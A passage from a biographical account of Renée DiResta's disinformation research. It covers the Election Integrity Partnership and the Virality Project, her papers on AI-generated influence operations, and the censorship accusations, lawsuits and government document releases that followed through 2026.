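In 2020 SIO also began studying rumours that Americans spread among themselves. Four of its students had interned at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American elections. They saw that no federal agency was responsible for correcting false claims about voting, partly because the First Amendment protects much of what Americans say on the subject. SIO consulted CISA and, 100 days before the election, formed the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP) with the University of Washington, Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. DiResta was one of the partnership's leaders.

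The Election Integrity Partnership's *The Long Fuse* (2021) limits the project to four kinds of content: false information about how to vote, attempts to frighten people away from voting, encouragement of fraud, and unfounded claims that the results were illegitimate. Attacks on a candidate's character were out of scope. The partnership used "misinformation" for any false, misleading or exaggerated claim, regardless of intent.

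Each case was filed as a ticket, which could cover one post or hundreds of links. The partnership's analysts opened 79% of the tickets. Another 16% came from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that forwarded reports from state and local election officials. The rest came from outside groups, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the Democratic National Committee. The EIP's list of these groups includes no Republican counterpart to the Democratic committee.

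A ticket went through up to three stages:

- A junior analyst, often a student, archived the post, decided whether it was in scope, looked for an existing fact-check and rated its urgency.
- A senior analyst traced where the claim had started and how it had spread, and looked for signs of coordination or foreign involvement.
- A manager decided whether to alert a platform or an election official, publish a correction, keep watching or close the ticket.

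In one case from October 2020, a civil society group reported a Facebook post with advice about marks on ballots that was well meant but wrong in some places. A junior analyst found people pasting the same text elsewhere. A senior analyst alerted Facebook and Twitter, and a manager informed the Center for Internet Security so election officials would know. An analyst kept the ticket open until the platforms replied.

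The analysts were supposed to alert a platform only if a post seemed to break that platform's published rules. The platform then decided whether to delete the post, suspend the account, cover the post with a warning, add a label, show it to fewer people or do nothing. Parler and Gab, which did little or no moderation, were not part of the arrangement.

The EIP handled 639 tickets within its scope between 3 September and 19 November 2020, 142 of them on election day. It alerted at least one outside organisation about 363 of them. The four main platforms answered most of the tickets they received:

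| Platform | Tickets sent | Tickets answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 220 | 185 | 84% |
| Facebook | 158 | 120 | 76% |
| Google | 46 | 41 | 89% |
| TikTok | 40 | 36 | 90% |

An answer meant only that the platform was looking into the matter. To find out what happened next, the researchers ran a program on 7 December that visited the 4,832 links in the tickets. Platforms had apparently acted on 35% of them. They had labelled 21% (about 1,015 links) and covered 1% with a warning, and 13% (about 630) had disappeared. The other 65% had not visibly changed. TikTok had the highest removal rate, at 64%.

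The removal figure is probably too high, because some users may have deleted their own posts. The figure for all action may be too low, because the program couldn't detect when a platform had shown a post to fewer people. These figures also don't measure the EIP's effect, because the researchers had no comparison group of similar posts that nobody reported, and the platforms were already searching for violations themselves.

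The fact-checking figures are also inconsistent. The EIP found an outside fact-check for 42% of its tickets, but when it divided tickets by engagement, the shares with a fact-check were 34%, 25% and 18%, which cannot average 42%. By either set of figures, most tickets had no outside fact-check. Some of these concerned threats of violence or had attracted too little attention for anyone to check, but for others the analysts had to judge for themselves whether a claim was misleading.

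About 72% of the tickets concerned claims that the election was illegitimate. Many started with an ordinary voter who had seen something odd. In Arizona, some voters feared that the felt-tip pens at polling stations would invalidate their ballots. Influencers with large followings, most of them on the right, combined such stories into one account of a stolen election. These proportions describe only what the EIP found, and its analysts concentrated on swing states and easily searched platforms.

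Fewer than 1% of tickets involved foreign interference. DiResta had assured senators in 2018 that her field did not arbitrate truth, but that was much harder to maintain at the EIP, which mostly dealt with Americans' own opinions and mistakes. This part of SIO's work later led to the accusations of censorship.

### The Virality Project

In 2021 DiResta also helped lead SIO's second coalition, the Virality Project, which used the same ticket system to track rumours about COVID-19 vaccines. Its reports went mainly to public health officials and doctors, so they could answer the rumours their patients were hearing.

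Analysts were more likely to make mistakes about vaccines than about elections. An election official can usually say when the polls close or whether a pen will spoil a ballot, but in 2021 nobody yet knew for certain how long a new vaccine's protection lasted or how common its rare side effects were, and official advice changed as evidence came in. A true story about one patient's reaction could also mislead people about the overall risk, so analysts had to decide whether to treat it as misinformation.

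### Papers on artificial intelligence

SIO began working on AI-written propaganda before ChatGPT existed. In October 2021, researchers from SIO, OpenAI and Georgetown University held a workshop on language models, programs that generate text. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023) presents the analysis that came out of the workshop. DiResta was one of its six authors.

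"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations", a 2023 paper DiResta co-wrote, considered how language models might change who runs influence operations, their methods and their material. Cheap text could bring in groups that couldn't afford a staff of writers. The models could also let an operation hold personal conversations with many targets at once, or word the same message a thousand different ways to evade investigators who search for copied text.

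Their proposed countermeasures fall into four stages:

- **Building the model:** developers could make its output easier to detect.
- **Access:** companies could restrict who uses a model and for what.
- **Distribution:** platforms could work with AI companies to find generated posts, or ask users to prove they are human, and publishers could attach records of where an image or article came from.
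- **Belief:** schools could teach media literacy, and developers could offer AI tools that help people judge what they read.

Each measure has a weakness. Limits on access fail once someone releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and requiring proof of humanity could endanger people who need anonymity. Goldstein and colleagues therefore recommended combining the measures because they expected none to be enough alone. *Unheard Voice* suggests another limit on the threat, since the operators it describes had plenty of text and fake faces but almost no audience.

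DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied about 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Together the images drew hundreds of millions of engagements, and one had 40 million views. Facebook was recommending them to people who didn't follow the pages, and many commenters seemed to think the images were real. The pages' owners apparently wanted money or followers and had no political aim. Some sent visitors to websites full of advertisements, while others tried to sell products that didn't exist. Because the sample included only pages that posted many AI-generated images, it can't show how common such images were on Facebook as a whole.

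By 2026, some real influence operations were using AI, but it wasn't necessarily what made them effective. One of the Pentagon-linked sites DiResta examined had an AI-generated newsreader, but the network got its audience by buying advertisements.

### Child safety

SIO also investigated the sexual exploitation of children online. Its 2023 investigation with The Wall Street Journal found that Instagram's recommendation software promoted networks that traded in abuse material. DiResta's Stanford profile lists *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (April 2024) among her publications. It covers the American system through which platforms report suspected abuse. Police receive far more of these reports than they can investigate and often can't tell which are urgent. DiResta was one of several contributors to this work and also helped draft policy recommendations on AI-generated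 abuse images.

### *Invisible Rulers*

DiResta brought much of this research together in *Invisible Rulers* (2024). The title comes from Edward Bernays, a public relations pioneer who wrote in 1928 about the unseen people who shape public opinion. DiResta argues that propaganda no longer needs a government or a newspaper owner behind it, because influencers, algorithms and crowds can produce it together. An influencer turns an event into a story that suits their followers. The followers share it and add supposed evidence. The platform's algorithms detect the activity and show the story to more people, which gives the influencer a reason to continue. The story about the Arizona pens spread in much the same way. People who spend enough time in such a loop end up in what DiResta calls "bespoke realities", with their own facts and trusted sources.

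Most of the remedies she proposes would change how platforms work rather than target individual posts. She favours giving users more control over their feeds, including through middleware, independent software that ranks posts in place of the platform's own. She also recommends small obstacles to impulsive sharing, more data for researchers and public education about propaganda techniques. She thinks institutions should answer rumours quickly and in plain language instead of waiting for them to fade.

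One difficulty is that the argument describes successful campaigns in general. Vaccinate California also had committed organisers, moving stories and supporters who spread them online. If propaganda requires neither a central organiser nor an intention to deceive, the term could cover nearly any popular movement, and people will tend to apply it to the movements they dislike. DiResta can reply that she is concerned with false claims and hidden sponsors. But then someone has to decide which claims are false, and giving people better control over their feeds doesn't settle that.

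## The censorship accusations, the court cases and Georgetown, 2023 to 2026

On 9 March 2023 the journalists Michael Shellenberger and Matt Taibbi told a House subcommittee that government agencies and technology companies were working together to suppress lawful speech. They called this the "censorship-industrial complex". Within weeks Shellenberger described DiResta as one of its leaders.

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private bodies, so a university may ask a platform to remove a post, and the platform may agree. Critics therefore accused SIO of acting as the government's proxy. They said officials who couldn't lawfully order a post's removal had the university ask for it instead.

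### Where the accusation came from

Much of the theory came from Mike Benz, a speechwriter in Donald Trump's first administration who worked at the State Department in the administration's last months. In April 2022 he launched the Foundation for Freedom Online, which published reports on what he called the censorship industry. Type Investigations' *How ideas of a vast censorship network moved from the online fringe* (2026) traces how these reports reached Congress through podcasts and conservative news sites. Its reporters collected nearly 30,000 tweets about the theory, and Benz had posted more of them than anyone else they examined. The count is incomplete because X caps its search results.

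Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022, gave Shellenberger and Taibbi internal company documents known as the "Twitter Files". Shellenberger later credited Benz with showing him that the government was involved. Taibbi told Type Investigations that the moderation he saw at Twitter in 2020 was slanted against American conservatives, but that he had seen the same techniques used on the left and the right around the world.

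Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chaired the subcommittee, opened an investigation and subpoenaed SIO. Shellenberger (2023) testified again that November and said the network's "law-breaking" was even worse than he had thought in March.

### The claims and DiResta's replies

Shellenberger's best evidence in Public is about how close SIO was to the government. The Atlantic Council's lab, an EIP partner, had written that the EIP came together "at the encouragement of" CISA, the election-security agency. In a 2021 talk for CISA, DiResta proposed a federal "Center of Excellence" that would work with platforms, academics and non-profits on new rumours, and Shellenberger called the proposed body a censorship centre.

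DiResta replies that no government agency directed or funded the EIP's reports to platforms. This is compatible with the Atlantic Council's sentence, since an agency can encourage a project without running it. The parts of her talk that Shellenberger quotes are mostly about answering rumours, for example by preparing messages and finding people a community trusts. But CISA's role at the start, and the tips the EIP accepted from a State Department office, gave critics a fair reason to ask how independent the project was.

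DiResta and Shellenberger also disagree about when SIO received its grant from the National Science Foundation. She wrote that it came after both the EIP's 2020 work and the Virality Project had ended. He answered that the foundation awarded it in July 2021, while the Virality Project was still running. If his date is right, she was wrong about the Virality Project, but the grant still came eight months after the election, too late to have paid for the EIP's 2020 work.

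Shellenberger's argument about the CIA is much weaker. He noted that DiResta's LinkedIn profile left out her student internship there and that Alex Stamos, her supervisor, had once said she "worked for the CIA". He wrote that spies often have no public affiliation with their agency and that people had told him nobody ever really retires from intelligence. He offered no evidence that she had any later connection to the CIA, and by his reasoning the lack of one can't count in her favour.

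Shellenberger also cited DiResta's 2018 testimony, in which she recommended a law against foreign propaganda. DiResta responded that she had long preferred labels to removals "in the majority of relevant situations". Shellenberger pointed out that this leaves a minority of situations in which she favours removal, and the Election Integrity Partnership did sometimes recommend it. DiResta also told him that a fact-check label was not censorship, but he thinks platforms have used labels to discredit legitimate opinions, including some about COVID-19 vaccines.

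### The dispute over 22 million tweets

Benz claimed that the EIP had got 22 million tweets censored. When America First Legal, an organisation founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued the researchers, it announced that they had tracked "22 Million Posts" as misinformation on Twitter alone (America First Legal, 2023).

The number comes from a count the EIP's researchers made after the election. They searched a database of old tweets to find out how widely the main rumours had spread, and found 21,897,364 related tweets. Nobody had sent Twitter a list of these tweets, of which about 7.1 million concerned Dominion voting machines and 2.9 million concerned the slogan "Stop the Steal".

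In *Corrections Are Censorship*, DiResta writes that roughly 4,800 links were reported to platforms, of which 2,890 were tweets. The popular figure is therefore about 7,600 times too high. She estimates that platforms removed around 10% of the links and labelled 25%, which differs slightly from the EIP's own report. Both sets of figures imply that platforms removed a few hundred tweets.

The false version has persisted. In his book *The Information State*, the journalist Jacob Siegel writes that the EIP "classified" 22 million tweets as misinformation incidents. That wording follows the EIP's report closely, but he places it just after a passage about takedown requests, and several reviewers concluded that the EIP had reported all 22 million. DiResta asked three publications for corrections. The Free Beacon made one, the Brownstone Institute did nothing, and The Baffler withdrew its review.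 Siegel then accused her of censoring the review, though she says she asked only for a correction.

### The House investigation

DiResta and her colleagues gave Jordan's subcommittee thousands of documents and sat for hours of recorded interviews. In November 2023 the subcommittee published a 104-page report that accused the EIP of taking part in a federal censorship operation. It also released the EIP's tickets, so anyone could check what the researchers had sent to platforms.

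According to DiResta, even this report did not argue that the EIP had reported 22 million tweets. Its argument relied more on the involvement of federal agencies, including the 15 tickets from the State Department's Global Engagement Center (GEC).

### *Murthy v. Missouri*

In the first big court case, two states and five social media users sued federal officials for pressing platforms to remove posts about subjects such as COVID-19. On 4 July 2023 Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, barred much of the government from communicating with platforms about such content. He wrote that the case arguably involved the worst attack on free speech in American history.

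DiResta was not a defendant, but the judge discussed her work. In *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, DiResta (2026) accuses the judge of inventing a quotation from her saying that the EIP was designed to "get around" legal limits, including the First Amendment.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, narrowed the order and removed the State Department and SIO from it. But the judges still thought the Biden administration had probably put unconstitutional pressure on platforms, according to the Free Speech Center's *Supreme Court rules for Biden administration in social media dispute*.

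The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three on 26 June 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which in a US federal court requires showing an injury traceable to the defendant. If an official complained about vaccine posts and Facebook later deleted one, that alone wouldn't be enough, because Facebook might have deleted it anyway under its own rules. Justice Amy Coney Barrett found no "concrete link" between the officials' actions and the restrictions the plaintiffs had suffered, as Howe (2024) reported in *Justices side with Biden over government’s influence on social media content moderation*.

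The court therefore left the main constitutional question undecided. FIRE's *Murthy v. Missouri* frames it as whether the government's requests turned the platforms' decisions into acts of the state. An official who emails Facebook to say that a post is false is using persuasion, but the message becomes coercion if the official also threatens an antitrust case unless Facebook deletes the post. Many real exchanges fall in between. DiResta (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Speech, Coercion, and the Myth of the Censorship Regime*, writing that officials may complain but may not use regulatory power to force a company to act.

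### *Hines v. Stamos*

America First Legal had filed its case against the researchers on 2 May 2023 on behalf of Jill Hines, co-director of the campaign group Health Freedom Louisiana, and Jim Hoft, founder of the news site The Gateway Pundit. The defendants included Stanford, Stamos, DiResta, Kate Starbird of the University of Washington, Graphika and the Atlantic Council. Hines and Hoft claimed that the defendants had conspired with the government to censor them, and sought damages for a class of "millions" of people.

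The defendants argued that they had too little connection with Louisiana for a court there to judge them. In December 2024 Doughty declined to dismiss the case and allowed discovery on that question, with each side required to hand over evidence. America First Legal's *VICTORY — U.S. District Court Denies Stanford Internet Observatory* quotes one of the group's lawyers as confident that the documents would show "active steps to censor citizens in Louisiana".

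Discovery turned up very little about Hines, and no message about her from the researchers to Facebook. On 8 September 2020 the Democratic National Committee sent the EIP more than 200 web pages and posts, including one in which Hines urged her followers to lobby for an end to the COVID-19 emergency. An EIP analyst marked her post as out of scope because it had nothing to do with the election. Facebook took action against her page at about the same time, citing its own policy on inauthentic behaviour, but left that post alone.

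Hoft had a better argument, because 19 tickets contained material from his site and the researchers had recommended that platforms remove some of it. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) reproduces Doughty's account of what followed. Some platforms replied that they were reviewing the content, some replied that it broke no rules, and some took action. In one case the platform had already labelled the post. None of the tickets showed that a platform had acted because of the researchers. Twitter suspended Hoft in February 2021, but the EIP's files contained no communication with Twitter about him in the lead-up.

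Doughty dismissed the case on 1 July 2026 because the plaintiffs lacked standing and the court lacked jurisdiction over the defendants. "Here, no one placed anything on Facebook's radar," he wrote about Hines. He first dismissed the case with prejudice, which would have prevented the plaintiffs from filing it again, but then issued a second order without that restriction.

Only Hines appealed. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 24 November 2026, in an opinion that DiResta quotes at length in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026). Hines relied on the fact that Facebook had moderated her page within a day of the Democratic committee's email. Her lawyers also suggested that Slack or Zoom messages might contain more, but they had never asked for them, and the judges refused to treat "the mere possibility of undiscovered communications" as evidence. The judges also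 noted that EIP participants "sometimes recommended actions" to platforms, but that the platforms took no detectable action in most instances.

DiResta reads more into these cases than the judges decided. She calls the censorship-industrial complex a fantasy "that has lost in every court that has examined the evidence". But in 2023 the Fifth Circuit found that some federal officials had probably broken the law, and the Supreme Court reversed it on standing without ruling that the officials' conduct was constitutional. The Trump administration settled another case, *Daily Wire v. State Department*, so no court resolved it. In *Hines* the judges decided only that two plaintiffs hadn't traced their injuries to the researchers. That is still a serious failure for a theory of mass censorship, because America First Legal had chosen both plaintiffs.

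Techdirt argues that the case should have failed even if platforms had followed every recommendation, because private researchers have their own First Amendment right to tell a company that a post breaks its rules. A dismissal for lack of standing does not resolve that argument either.

### The end of the Stanford Internet Observatory

Stanford did not renew DiResta's contract when it ran out in June 2024. The university denied that it was dismantling SIO because of outside pressure. It said SIO's founding grants would soon run out and that its work on child safety and other subjects would continue under new leadership.

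DiResta blames the lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure. She says Stanford spent a seven-figure sum on the investigations and litigation. She is grateful for its legal defence but criticizes it for not answering the accusations in public. Her explanation and Stanford's could both be true, because donors may well hesitate to fund a programme that Congress is investigating. However, neither Stanford nor DiResta, who lost her job there, is a neutral witness.

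Sources also disagree about when SIO closed. America First Legal dates the closure to June 2024, while DiResta writes on her website that Stanford wound SIO down in 2025. The two dates probably mark different stages, the end of SIO's election research in 2024 and the closure of the rest the following year.

### Georgetown and Lawfare

In October 2024 DiResta became an associate research professor at Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy, where she works in the Massive Data Institute and the Tech & Public Policy programme. She is also a contributing editor at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, where she writes articles and co-hosts podcasts.

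Some of her research builds on the proposals in *Invisible Rulers* for giving users more control over what they see. This includes work on bridging algorithms, which favour content liked by people who usually disagree. X's Community Notes, a system in which users add corrections to posts, works this way. In a simplified example, a note that 60 people on each side find helpful would beat one that 900 people on only one side find helpful. This makes it harder for a large, organised group to win by numbers alone, but a correct note that one side dislikes may never appear.

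She also studies AI-enabled fraud, such as scams and impersonation, and ways for people to prove that they are human. A benefits office that receives 1,000 applications needs to know that they came from 1,000 people, not one person using software. It could ask everyone for a passport, but if every website did so, companies and governments could track people across the internet. DiResta is looking for methods that prove someone is a real person without revealing who they are.

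She also works on how universities, scientific bodies and government agencies should respond when a rumour about them moves from social media to the press, hearings and lawsuits. She experienced this herself at Stanford, which may make her less detached about it.

Her Lawfare articles often check official claims against documents. *Retconning ‘Russiagate’* (DiResta, 2025) examined a CIA review that questioned the agency's "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had hoped to help Trump win in 2016.

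In August 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) warned that the number of accounts does not measure their effect. She cited a case from 2022, when Twitter gave researchers data on six networks that had targeted that year's midterm elections. Twitter had linked three to China and three to Iran. SIO and the Atlantic Council's lab counted 705,864 tweets from these networks and found that 592,333, or 84%, had received no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements, but Americans dominated the conversations the networks tried to enter.

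### The "GEC Files" and the "USAID Files"

By 2026 the people who had accused DiResta of censorship had allies in government, and some held government posts. Congress voted to defund the GEC in late 2024, and the State Department closed its successor in April 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then promised, in an interview with Benz, to release documents that he said would prove censorship.

On 21 August 2026 Sarah Rogers, an under secretary of state, published what she called the GEC Files in a series of posts on X. She said they showed that the EIP had "functioned as a government censorship-by-proxy operation". In her account, the GEC was supposed to counter foreign propaganda but wanted to target Trump's supporters, so it passed their posts to the EIP, hoping platforms would take them down.

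In *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation*, DiResta (2026) checked this against the tickets that Jordan's subcommittee had released almost three years earlier. She found 15 from the GEC, with 192 links in total, some of which EIP analysts had added. Thirteen named a foreign state outlet or proxy, such as the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik. The EIP raised nine of the 15 tickets with technology companies, but not the other six. No ticket contained a request from the GEC to remove anything.

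DiResta also opened the links and found that much of the material was still online without a label. This is weaker evidence, because Twitter has changed owners since 2020 and may have removed labels or restored posts.

Rogers's main example is a ticket about leaked video calls in which left-wing activists and federal employees discussed what to do after the election. The GEC analyst who filed it wrote that the possible involvement of Americans prevented any further investigation, but that foreign media were likely to spread the story. Three days later the same analyst reported that Sputnik had spread it. This ticket fits Rogers's theory better than the others, since a government employee passed on material about Americans that the GEC could not investigate itself. But the analyst's stated reason was foreign propaganda, and one such ticket does not amount to a censorship programme.

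Rogers also wrote that the EIP had tracked nearly half a million tweets about the calls. The exact figure, 475,581, comes from the same post-election count as the 22 million.

Benz released his "USAID Files" on 24 November 2026, the day of the Fifth Circuit's ruling. Since 2022 he had argued that USAID, the US foreign aid agency, was a tool of censorship, and in late 2024 he told the podcast host Joe Rogan that it also helped the Pentagon and the intelligence services. Musk, who led the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, shared a glowing summary of the interview, and the administration shut the agency down in 2025. Benz later took a post at what remains of the agency.

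DiResta responded the next day that the documents showed fairly routine contact between USAID and platforms, some of it about death threats against the agency's employees. She added that the officials seemed anxious to avoid jawboning, or informal government pressure on a private company. She promised a full analysis in Lawfare.
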